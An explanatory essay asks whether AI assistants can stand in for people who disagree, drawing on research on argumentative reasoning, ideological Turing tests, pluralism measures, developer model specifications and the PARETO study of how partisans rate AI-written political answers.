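# Can an AI assistant stand in for people who disagree with you?

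## What do people who disagree add to someone's thinking?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Many people now use them to think through political and moral questions on which others disagree. Besides supplying facts, an assistant can, on request, write the strongest case for the other side (a steelman) or a debate in which it writes every speaker's lines. People have traditionally got these things from one another. Whether an assistant can replace people who disagree depends on what those people contribute, which psychologists and political theorists were studying long before AI assistants existed.

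Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, did not know how to vote in the dozens of local contests on her 2026 ballot. She photographed it and turned to Claude, partly on a lark, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes other voters who used AI to research their midterm ballots and pick candidates. About half of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts the share who use them to learn about elections at 10 to 15 percent. In Britain, the AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used chatbots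 to look for political information. These surveys don't measure how many people ask for the case against their own view.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, which includes arguments for many of the positions people hold. They then train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, a stage called post-training. This turns the model into an assistant, which answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a certain manner. A company that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. Changes to the training, the system prompt or the wording of the user's request can change what the assistant writes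 about a contested question.

### What the neighbour can offer

Suppose a ballot like Taylor's includes a measure to cap rents, and the voter leans towards supporting it. She could talk it over with an assistant, or with a neighbour who rents out two apartments and plans to vote no.

The neighbour may have arguments she would not have found. Perhaps he has put off replacing a roof because he expects the cap to pass, and he can explain what that will mean for his tenants. People on one side of a question often know things the other side does not, and have had more reason to collect the points in their favour.

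He can also correct her picture of what opponents believe. She may suppose that people who vote no care little about poor tenants, and then learn that he wants the city to pay part of their rent out of taxes. Without him she might spend the evening refuting a position that few of her opponents hold. (The ideological Turing test, which asks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that its holders take it for one of their own, checks for exactly this kind of accuracy.)

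He pushes back when she gives a weak reply. If she says that landlords can always absorb the cost, he can keep asking how he is supposed to do that with his mortgage and insurance bill. People have no need to improve an argument that nobody challenges. In early studies of everyday argument, people thought for a few minutes about a question such as whether to restore the military draft, then defended their view to an experimenter. Their arguments were shallow. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), a review that covers this work, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber point out that the experimenter never challenged anyone. When Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had people debate a topic, the quality of their arguments improved significantly.

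The neighbour's fourth contribution is that she is willing to listen to him, which depends on her as much as on him. Without it, the others are wasted. She may listen to a man who has fed her cat for ten years but not to a stranger whose lawn has a sign for a party she opposes. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) note that emotional commitment and group identity make people resist contrary ideas when others offer them, and that such encounters can leave people more certain than is justified. Real opponents often fail to get a hearing, which gives an assistant an opportunity.

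Finally, his vote is evidence. If she knows that he is careful and well informed, his opposition to the measure gives her some reason to doubt her own view, even before he explains why he opposes it. Mercier and Sperber write that when a highly trusted source contradicts what a person believes, she has to revise either the belief or the trust. His opposition counts as this kind of evidence only if it is sincere. Psychologists call sincere disagreement authentic dissent, and John Stuart Mill had something close to it in mind when he asked that people hear arguments from those who actually believe them.

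A source of disagreement can make some of these five contributions without the others. A campaign leaflet, for example, offers new arguments but no resistance. Furious relatives do resist, but people don't listen to them. An opinion poll shows that many people disagree, but not that any of them has thought about the issue. An assistant might also make some of the five contributions well and others badly, so each needs separate evidence.

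### Why people reason towards their own side

The voter could in principle work out the neighbour's arguments herself, but people seldom do this well. The best-known explanation is Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning.

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean reaching a conclusion with the reasons for accepting it in mind. People reach most conclusions without being aware of any reasons, as when they recognise a face or sense that a friend is annoyed. A tradition that goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks holds that reasoning exists to improve the individual's own beliefs. Mercier and Sperber hold that it evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their attempts to persuade.

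Mercier and Sperber point out that listeners gain from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they check who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already believe. These checks sometimes block messages that are true and useful. A speaker the listener does not simply trust can get past them by giving reasons the listener can examine. She mostly needs arguments for her own side, while a listener who wants to be well informed needs to judge fairly. Mercier and Sperber therefore predict that people will be strongly biased when they produce arguments and much less biased when they evaluate them. A person thinking alone has nobody to test the arguments this bias produces. Among people who disagree but share an interest in the truth, the bias becomes useful, because each side searches hard for its own best case and the others test it.

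Experiments with a four-card puzzle provide striking evidence of what people who disagree can add. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most pick E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About 10 percent of people get this right alone, but the figure reached 80 percent in experiments where people worked in groups. Transcripts show that most members changed their answers only once the others had thoroughly convinced them, rather than simply deferring to the cleverest person.

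In another version, the rule was that every member of a group had a certain trait. When the rule attached an unflattering trait to the participants' own group, more than half answered correctly, compared with fewer than 20 percent in the other conditions. These participants had no partner either, so wanting to prove the rule wrong was enough to bring out an ability that most people evidently have but do not use on their own conclusions.

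It is less clear how far this applies to rent control. The card puzzle has an answer that one member of a group can demonstrate to the rest, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that group work has very mixed results across tasks of all kinds. On political questions, the evidence for the bias is clearer than the evidence that discussion corrects it. In a 1979 experiment, defenders and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime, with nearly identical methods and opposite results. Participants consistently rated the study that contradicted their opinion as much more poorly conducted. When people who already agree discuss a question, each adds reasons that nobody criticises, and their shared opinion tends to harden.

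The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci accepts that the bias exists but doubts that the theory explains it. In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), he asks what a speaker gains by making other people believe whatever she already believes. Manipulating them into believing what suits her would benefit her. A bias towards her existing beliefs, however, helps to spread those beliefs whether or not they are true and whether or not spreading them benefits her. If she persuades her neighbours of her views about where to find food, she may end up with more food, because they help to gather it, or with less. Dogramaci argues that the bias would have had no evolutionary advantage unless sharing one's beliefs is generally beneficial.

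This is a good objection to the evolutionary story, but it doesn't affect the practical point. Dogramaci himself calls the bias one of the most widely documented findings in cognitive psychology, and a voter deciding alone has it whatever its origin. The evidence on how people evaluate arguments is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that a good opposing argument will be enough. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) lists studies in which people judged everyday arguments to be better when they agreed with the conclusions. Mercier and Sperber reply, in effect, that people in such studies have stopped evaluating and started producing rebuttals. That may be right, but the voter who receives an excellent case against the rent cap may do the same.

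### What people can do without a partner

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, is more hopeful about solitary thought. In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2003), he starts from the problem that millions of citizens cannot all talk to one another. Ralston (2010) explains in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* that Goodin rejects two usual remedies. A small sample deliberating on everyone's behalf might not reach the result the whole population would have reached. Letting everyone speak in public, with no assurance that anyone in power will engage with what they say, gives everyone "a voice but no one a hearing". Goodin instead proposes that citizens do much of their deliberating in their own heads, weighing the reasons for and against a policy and imagining themselves in the place of those it affects. Other people then need to be "imaginatively present" more than present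 in conversation. He means this to supplement public discussion.

Some evidence supports him. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. But this was one jury on one issue, and the jurors were reflecting on material that other people had given them. A voter who imagines her opponents has only what she already knows about them, and if she is wrong about them, she won't find out by imagining them harder. Niemeyer later endorsed, in *How Deliberation Happens*, the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups.

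*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) tested whether prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduces the bias. Its two experiments, with 150 participants, examined how people take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made it more salient. Both prompts corrected the bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People who try to be fair may believe that they already are, whereas considering the opposite gives them something definite to do. Somebody still has to prompt them, but an assistant could easily do that.

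Zavala and Kuhn (2017), in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, went further and had people write both sides of an argument. They gave 60 undergraduates a list of a troubled city's problems and the promises of two invented candidates for mayor. A randomly chosen half wrote a dialogue between two television commentators, each backing one candidate. The other half wrote an essay on the merits of both. Every student then wrote a short television script supporting their preferred candidate.

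Twenty-five of the 30 dialogue writers compared the candidates across several issues at once, against 9 of the 30 essay writers. The groups also differed in their television scripts, which were about equally long. In the scripts, 60 percent of the essay group made at least one claim with no support ("She is reliable, trustworthy, organized"), against 20 percent of the dialogue group. Dialogue writers also mentioned more of the city's problems, 2.07 on average against 1.23, and more of the candidates' proposals, 3.53 against 2.27. Zavala and Kuhn report much larger odds ratios, up to nearly 40 for criticisms of a candidate. The plain counts are a better guide to the size of the effect, because the odds ratios compare each kind of statement with unsupported claims, which the dialogue group hardly ever made.

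Afterwards the students read two historians' conflicting accounts of a fictitious war and explained why the accounts differed. Eight of the essay writers, and none of the dialogue writers, mostly treated knowledge as certain fact, which would mean that any disagreement comes from missing information or one side's error. Zavala and Kuhn had not measured the students' views of knowledge beforehand, so they cannot say that the exercise changed them.

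This is an encouraging result for an hour's work by one person, but the case was an easy one. The candidates were invented, so the students had no prior loyalty to overcome, and the researchers gave them both platforms, so they did not have to discover what the other side thought. The researchers also asked the dialogue group for "the most well argued debate you can construct", but gave the essay group no similar encouragement. Zavala and Kuhn add that the dialogue task may have been more engaging. No group argued with a real person, so we can't tell from this study how much of the benefit of live disagreement an imagined exchange provides. Zavala and Kuhn call the imagined exchange "a less desirable but still productive substitute".

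Zavala and Kuhn attribute the benefit to the work of switching sides, in which the writer had to build a case, attack it and then repair it. Someone who asks an assistant for a staged debate leaves that work to the assistant and reads the result. In research that Zavala and Kuhn cite, students learned more from a video of a learner struggling with a tutor than from a video of the tutor alone, but other studies they cite suggest that watching an exchange may achieve little unless the observer then does something with it.

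## What would count as a faithful statement of an opposing view?

Suppose the voter who leans towards the rent cap asks an assistant for a page on the case against it. Whether the page is good depends on what she wanted it for. If she wanted to test her own view, it should contain a steelman, the best argument available, even if her neighbour has never thought of it. If she wanted to know what he and people like him think, they should be able to read the page and accept it as their own view, which is the standard of the ideological Turing test. People also oppose a rent cap for different reasons, and the page's coverage is the share of those reasons it includes.

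A statement of an opposing view can be better than the holder's own version, or it can be one she accepts, and these two standards are easy to confuse. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that debaters should restate their target's position so well that the target thanks them and wishes she had put it that way. That rule requires a statement to meet both standards, but often a statement meets only one.

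### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on the economics site Econlib (2011), naming it after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this. In his test, he would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, because libertarians learn mainstream economics as part of their degree and liberals can graduate without learning any libertarian arguments.

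Caplan's test is meant to show whether someone can state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". A steelman is supposed to be more persuasive than that, and it may fail the test for this reason. Many believers' own arguments are rougher because nobody has challenged them, so a judge who reads a careful argument that already answers the main objections may suspect that an outsider wrote it. Someone who only wants to pass would do better to learn the typical arguments than the best ones.

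Even a sincere believer can arouse this suspicion. In a comment under Caplan's post, David Friedman recalled defending Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, to a stranger at Harvard. The stranger, who had clearly never heard Friedman's arguments and had no ready answer to them, finally asked, tentatively, whether he was defending these positions as a joke. The stranger was no Goldwater supporter, so he was not the judge Caplan had in mind. Tone can also give a writer away. Ilya Somin, another libertarian, tried writing as a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he attributed this partly to using too little aggressive rhetoric and partly to his readers being on their guard because they knew he was a libertarian.

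How much the objection matters depends on who the judges are and what they have to decide. A sophisticated argument wouldn't stand out among five people with doctorates. If a judge only has to say whether she accepts a statement of her view, without guessing who wrote it, she may accept an argument she could never have come up with herself.

Suppose the assistant tells the voter that a rent cap discourages people from moving. Tenants who pay far below the market rent stay put after their children leave home, so one person occupies three bedrooms while a family down the street shares one. An economist considers this the strongest argument against the cap. The voter reads it out at a meeting of homeowners and small landlords who all plan to vote no. Hardly anyone there has thought of it, and most say it isn't their reason, so it fails the ideological Turing test even though it passes as a steelman.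 Then a man says, "It's my building, and the city doesn't pay my mortgage," and everyone nods. His argument fails as a steelman because the voter could answer it in two sentences, but it would tell her more about the people she disagrees with.

### How well people do

Brand, Brady and Stafford turned Caplan's idea into an experiment on three disputes in Britain: Covid-19 vaccines, Brexit and veganism. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each topic. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might, which made 1,200 reasons per topic. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each topic, then rated 60 reasons each on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each reason went to ten raters from each side, and no rater knew which side the writer was on. The study therefore recruited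 1,800 people, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 1,200, which matches the raters alone.

Brand and colleagues set the pass mark by averaging the ratings that supporters of a view gave to one another's reasons and rounding the result to the nearest point on the scale. A reason written by an opponent passed if supporters rated it at least that highly.

| View stated | Supporters' average rating of reasons by fellow supporters | Supporters' average rating of reasons by opponents | Share of opponents' reasons that passed |
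|---|---|---|---|
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| For remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |

A pass rate of 54 percent may be better than it sounds, because the pass mark is an average and some genuine reasons must fall below it too. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures are a surprising failure or a surprising success. The average ratings are easier to interpret. Opponents' versions scored lower than genuine reasons in every row, by at most three quarters of a point.

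The researchers helped the writers by putting every reason into the first person and cutting out the insults before raters saw them. A remark about "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" became a plain statement by someone who thinks so. That editing makes sense in a study of whether people know their opponents' reasons, but nobody would remove the insults in a real conversation.

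A more serious problem is that the raters reported whether they agreed with a reason, not whether they recognised it as their own side's. Non-vegans rated the reasons for veganism slightly higher, at 4.55, than the reasons against it. Their average for their own side's reasons rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass as a non-vegan by writing something that left non-vegans indifferent. When Brand and colleagues applied a stricter rule, which required a reason to be rated at least "agree", the vegans' pass rate dropped from 71 to 32 percent, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71. The veganism figures are therefore the weakest evidence in the table that people understand their opponents.

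Brand and colleagues had thought that people in a minority might do better, since they hear the opposing view more often, but vegans and vaccine refusers did no better than the people they were imitating. Writers who said they often discussed the topic with people who disagreed were also no more likely to pass. The study relied on their own reports and did not measure what those discussions were like, but the result is a reason not to assume that contact with opponents teaches people what their opponents think. On the main pass mark, writers who passed also showed little more respect for the other side than those who failed. On veganism, 58 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, against 56 percent of those who failed. The gap was larger on the strict rule, at 70 percent against 44 percent.

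The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues ran a version closer to Caplan's, in which readers had to spot the impostors. According to Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans in 2019 to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. About half had to write as members of the party they opposed, and writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, judged which were real, and could earn up to $4 for correct answers.

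In this experiment, Democrats and Republicans did no better than chance at picking out the fake members of their own party. One reader of Caplan's post had predicted that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool liberals much more easily than conservatives. Committed partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates.

The fakes did differ from genuine statements in ways that readers missed, since a statistical model sorted the statements correctly about 70 percent of the time. Readers were also too willing to believe that a statement was real. And an impostor has few chances to slip up in 100 words, since nearly everyone knows which party favours abortion rights and which wants less immigration, whereas Caplan's judges would have had an hour to ask questions. According to Experimental History, Mike Yeomans got a contrary result, finding that people were not good at pretending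 to support or oppose ObamaCare, the American health insurance law of 2010.

Ordinary people, then, can often write a short statement that their opponents accept. An assistant that does the same has matched what many users could write themselves if asked. To add much, it has to offer better arguments, offer a wider range of them, or hold up under questioning. Research on AI has borrowed more from the British design than from Caplan's vote. Approval scores, for example, are the average ratings that people on one side give to an AI answer.

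### The range of reasons

A statement that one opponent accepts may leave out what matters most to another. Brand and colleagues did not ask their writers for good reasons, because they think open-mindedness is more about appreciating the variety of reasons people have than about constructing the best one. But their raters judged each reason separately, so a writer could have passed three times by giving the same reason in different words.

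In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) formally define a response as Overton pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. These answers form the question's Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Researchers could find the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support.

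*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) divides this standard into two measures. Let H be the set of views people hold on a question and M the set of views the model includes. H ∩ M is the set of views in both, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of views in it.

Coverage = |H ∩ M| / |H|

Validity = |H ∩ M| / |M|

Coverage is the share of human-held views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. To continue the invented example, suppose a survey of people who oppose the rent cap turns up five reasons:

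- Landlords will put off repairs.
- Builders will build less.
- Owners have a right to set their own prices.
- Small landlords can't absorb rising costs.
- The city should help poor tenants directly.

The assistant lists four reasons. Three match the survey, but nobody surveyed gave the fourth, the economist's argument about half-empty apartments. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60 percent, and its validity is 3/4, or 75 percent. When the voter asks for more, the assistant gives ten reasons, including all five from the survey. Coverage rises to 100 percent, but validity falls to 50 percent because the other five reasons are not in the survey. Wu and Bodhwani insist on reporting both measures because a model can improve its coverage just by writing more.

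Including the economist's argument lowers validity, even if it is the best argument given. For a voter who wants to test her own view, lower validity would be a bad reason to leave it out. The two measures suit someone who wants to know what people think.

Before doing the arithmetic, someone also has to decide whether "landlords will let buildings rot" is the same reason as "I can't afford to fix the roof," and whether a reason counts if one opponent in a hundred gives it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set of answers can produce false balance, making a fringe view look equal to a common one, and they suggest saying how much support each answer has. This matters because people can know their opponents' arguments and still be wrong about how common they are. Experimental History cites studies in which Republicans overestimated how many Democrats want open borders, and Democrats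 underestimated how many Republicans think immigration can be good.

Researchers often have an AI model do the matching and judging. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking its judgements against people's, particularly for views the model may have little information about. When Mastroianni's group gave some of its party statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, the model was even more likely than the human readers to accept fakes as real, and it classified a sarcastic fake as the work of a real Democrat.

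There is little evidence so far on how models score. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that met their criteria for measuring some kind of pluralism against real people. Only four of these dealt with covering the range of views, and all four used a general population. None looked at the range within a particular subgroup, which the voter would need to learn how opponents of rent control differ among themselves.

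### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". This is the steelman standard, but it covers only most viewpoints and applies only when the user asks. Claude should also try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is a loose form of coverage, since two perspectives would be enough to meet it.

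This guidance does not include the ideological Turing test as a standard. Anthropic does want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, but they could see it that way without recognising their own reasons in what Claude writes for their side. A voter who wants her neighbour's reasons would do better to ask for the ones opponents of the cap give most often than for the best case against it.

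Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults. Anthropic gives the example of a debate-practice service, which may switch off balanced perspectives to provide one-sided material. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. The company also aims for Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth (Fortune, 2025), and it tests this with paired prompts from opposite sides. Equal treatment does not ensure faithfulness, because giving two equally shallow statements would also be equal treatment.

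OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The revision of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises it around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

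None of the five values settles whether to present the strongest case, the recognisable case or the full range. Human agency could justify any of them, since people choosing for themselves need both good arguments and knowledge of what others think. An earlier version of the Model Spec was more direct about contested subjects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from that version which calls refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda". A model that followed this principle would not refuse to explain the case against a rent cap, but the principle doesn't specify how good the explanation has to be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the October 2026 changes in *OpenAI Updates Its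 Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

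## Do people recognise their own side in what a model writes for it?

In the invented meeting about the rent cap, the homeowners could say at once whether an argument was theirs. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave real people a similar chance in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues, from abortion to school vouchers, and published the ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They wanted to define political neutrality for AI, so they had to measure how much people approve of a case that a model has written for their own side.

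### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues sorted people by their view of each issue rather than by party. They searched past polls for a question that captured the main disagreement, such as whether abortion should be legal, and used each participant's answer to assign them to a side. This was sensible because most participants took the conservative side on some issues and the liberal side on others.

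The researchers then took ten questions per issue from Reddit and edited them lightly. Some were neutral, such as a request for opinions on gun control, and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of up to about 150 words, or 1,600 in total.

Five of the eight were default answers, which GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick wrote without being told which side to take. GPT 5.4 also wrote two single-side answers, one from each side's perspective. It was told to state the arguments as facts, without attributing them to "supporters" or adding disclaimers. It then condensed these two answers into a balanced one, with a paragraph of equal length for each side and a closing paragraph that endorsed neither. The "for" side came first in half of the balanced answers.

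Each participant gave a position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each. Participants knew that an AI had written each answer, but not which model or what instructions it had been given. They then rated seven statements on a five-point scale, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response includes my view". To calculate approval scores, the researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "neither agree nor disagree" to 0.5, "agree" to 0.75 and "strongly agree" to 1. A score of 0.75 therefore means that the average response was "agree", not that three quarters of readers approved.

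| Answer | Score from the conservative side | Score from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, conservative side's case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side's case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Only about 19 people read any one answer, but each row averages roughly 3,700 ratings.

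GPT 5.4's default answers pleased liberals much more than conservatives, by the widest gap of the five models. Yet when the researchers told it to argue the conservative side, conservatives approved of the result about as much as liberals approved of the case for theirs (the two scores were 0.74 and 0.75). So a model's default answers don't reliably show how well it can write for the side that likes them less. Conservatives preferred their own side's case to every other kind of answer on 17 of the 20 issues, and liberals did so on 14.

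More surprisingly, people who read a case against their own position gave it 0.47 or 0.48 on average, just below "neither agree nor disagree". Taking the reader's side rather than the opposite one added only about 0.27 to the score, so a good deal of approval must depend on something else, and much of that seems to be the quality of the writing. Among people who liked a single-side answer, 87 percent praised its clarity and 78 percent its respectful tone.

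Loaded questions lowered people's approval of the answers, especially default answers. So someone who asks an assistant why landlords are so greedy may get an answer that people like less than the answer to a neutral version of the question.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues were testing a rule that Stray (2025) had proposed in an earlier essay, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Under this rule, which he called maximum equal approval, an assistant should answer a contested question in the way that the most people on each side would accept, provided that both sides accept it equally. He took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately, even though they still disagree.

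In the PARETO paper the rule takes a mathematical form. Let x be the user's question and y a possible answer, and let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval scores that the two sides give to that answer. Some answers are plainly worse than others, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Removing all of these leaves a set called the Pareto frontier, P(x). The answer of maximum equal approval, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

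y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

("Argmin" means the answer that makes the expression after it as small as possible.)

The researchers applied the rule to each issue separately, but the averages in the table can show how it works. Grok's default answers have almost no gap, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both sides gave the balanced answers higher scores, so Grok's are not on the frontier. Gemini's and Llama's default answers are also off it, because Claude's did at least as well with both sides. Among the answers that remain, the balanced ones win because they have the smallest gap, at 0.01. The gap is 0.06 for Claude's default answers, 0.12 for GPT 5.4's, and more than 0.25 for either single-side case.

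They also won on 12 of the 20 issues taken separately. In theory only one point on the frontier can win, because moving along the frontier raises one side's score and lowers the other's, so the two scores can be equal only once. But the researchers could compare only eight kinds of answer, and someone might write a better one.

Stray and colleagues hope the rule will bring out the strongest fair arguments on each side. The idea is that people won't approve of a weak case for their own view, and their opponents won't approve of a misleading one. But they also cite the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If a stronger argument for one side seems less fair to the other, an assistant could score higher on equal approval by making both cases milder. That would suit someone who wants a source everyone trusts, but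 not a voter who wants to test her view against the strongest case against it.

The survey's wording also matters. In his essay, Stray wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want. The headline scores in PARETO come from "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the second question. Stray and colleagues reply that ratings of all the survey statements were correlated and produced similar results. Part of that agreement may only reflect how differently people rate a case for their side and a case against it. It doesn't show that approval ratings can be used to tell a faithful account of someone's view from a merely pleasant one.

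### What balance costs

Approval on each side was 0.06 lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued the reader's own side. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2 percent. Stray and colleagues conclude that partisans might be content to use a balanced assistant.

Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. Some participants did feel this way, including one reader of a balanced answer on school vouchers who objected that "there are not two sides of this coin" and that supporters of vouchers were wrong.

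The study can't rule out length as another explanation. The balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph, while the single-side answer argued one side throughout. Someone who opposes abortion may have disliked the other side's paragraph, or may have found his own side's paragraph too short. To separate the two, researchers would have to show people only the short paragraph for their own side.

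Even on the hardest issues, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both sides. These scores are encouraging, but 0.60 is closer to indifference than to "agree".

### What readers thought was missing

Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The researchers used GPT-5 and their own reading to list common reasons, then had a smaller model mark which ones appeared in each comment. They counted an answer as disliked if its average rating over the seven statements was 0.25 or lower. This happened in 8 percent of all cases and 14 percent of cases with single-side answers.

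These complaints come from both sides together. The most common one about single-side answers, at 60 percent, was that they were one-sided. Presumably most of the people who said so were opponents, who had no reason to look for their own view in the answer. The other complaints are better clues to what a believer might find missing:

- 39 percent said that the answer oversimplified the issue.
- 15 percent said that it ignored context or how things work in the real world.
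- 12 percent said that it offered generic or boilerplate talking points.
- 6 percent objected to cost-benefit reasoning about a moral question, which some found dehumanising.
- 5 percent said that it misrepresented a view.

These are shares of a small group. Participants read single-side answers about 7,400 times, so the boilerplate complaint came up roughly 125 times and the cost-benefit complaint about 60 times. These counts leave out people who were mildly disappointed.

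Still, the cost-benefit complaint suggests that a model can argue for a side's conclusion but leave out that side's reasons. Suppose a man opposes the death penalty because he thinks the state has no right to kill. A page on the cost of appeals supports his conclusion, and he might approve of it, but it leaves out his own reason. The homeowner who thinks the city has no business setting his rents might likewise find his reason missing from a page on housing supply.

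One sample answer from the survey responds to a loaded question about how anyone could accept that a refugee's child, born in a new country, must remain an outsider there. The answer defends ending birthright citizenship, which makes anyone born in the United States a citizen. It argues that citizenship should follow from political allegiance and lawful status rather than place of birth, and that such a child could still become a citizen through naturalisation or laws written for refugees. The case is competent and answers the question, and many supporters would probably accept it. But it reads like a policy brief, with nothing about people's everyday lives or grievances.

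The model that marked the comments classed 32 percent of those from people who liked a single-side answer as praising it for stating the user's view accurately and respectfully, sometimes more clearly than the user had, compared with 16 percent for balanced answers. Some readers of PARETO's answers evidently felt that a model had met Dennett's standard for restating someone's position.

### The missing human comparison

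AI models wrote all 1,600 answers in PARETO, so we can't tell whether a real conservative would score higher or lower than 0.74 with other conservatives. A perfect 1 is the wrong benchmark, because people don't give full marks to their own side either. In the British experiment, supporters' average ratings of one another's reasons, converted to the same scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. GPT 5.4's scores would fall in the upper half of that range, though the British raters judged single reasons on other topics and said whether they agreed with them.

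Participants in PARETO knew that every answer came from an AI, so they also didn't have to spot an impostor, as the judges in Caplan's test would. They could approve of the answer about birthright citizenship and still be certain that no supporter they knew would have written it.

The single-side answers also all came from GPT 5.4, so the study doesn't show whether Claude or Grok would write as well for both sides. Nor does it show whether GPT 5.4 would do as well in a longer exchange. The simplest improvement would be to ask people committed to each side to answer the same 200 questions, mix their answers with the AI ones, and ask readers whether they approve of each answer and who they think wrote it.

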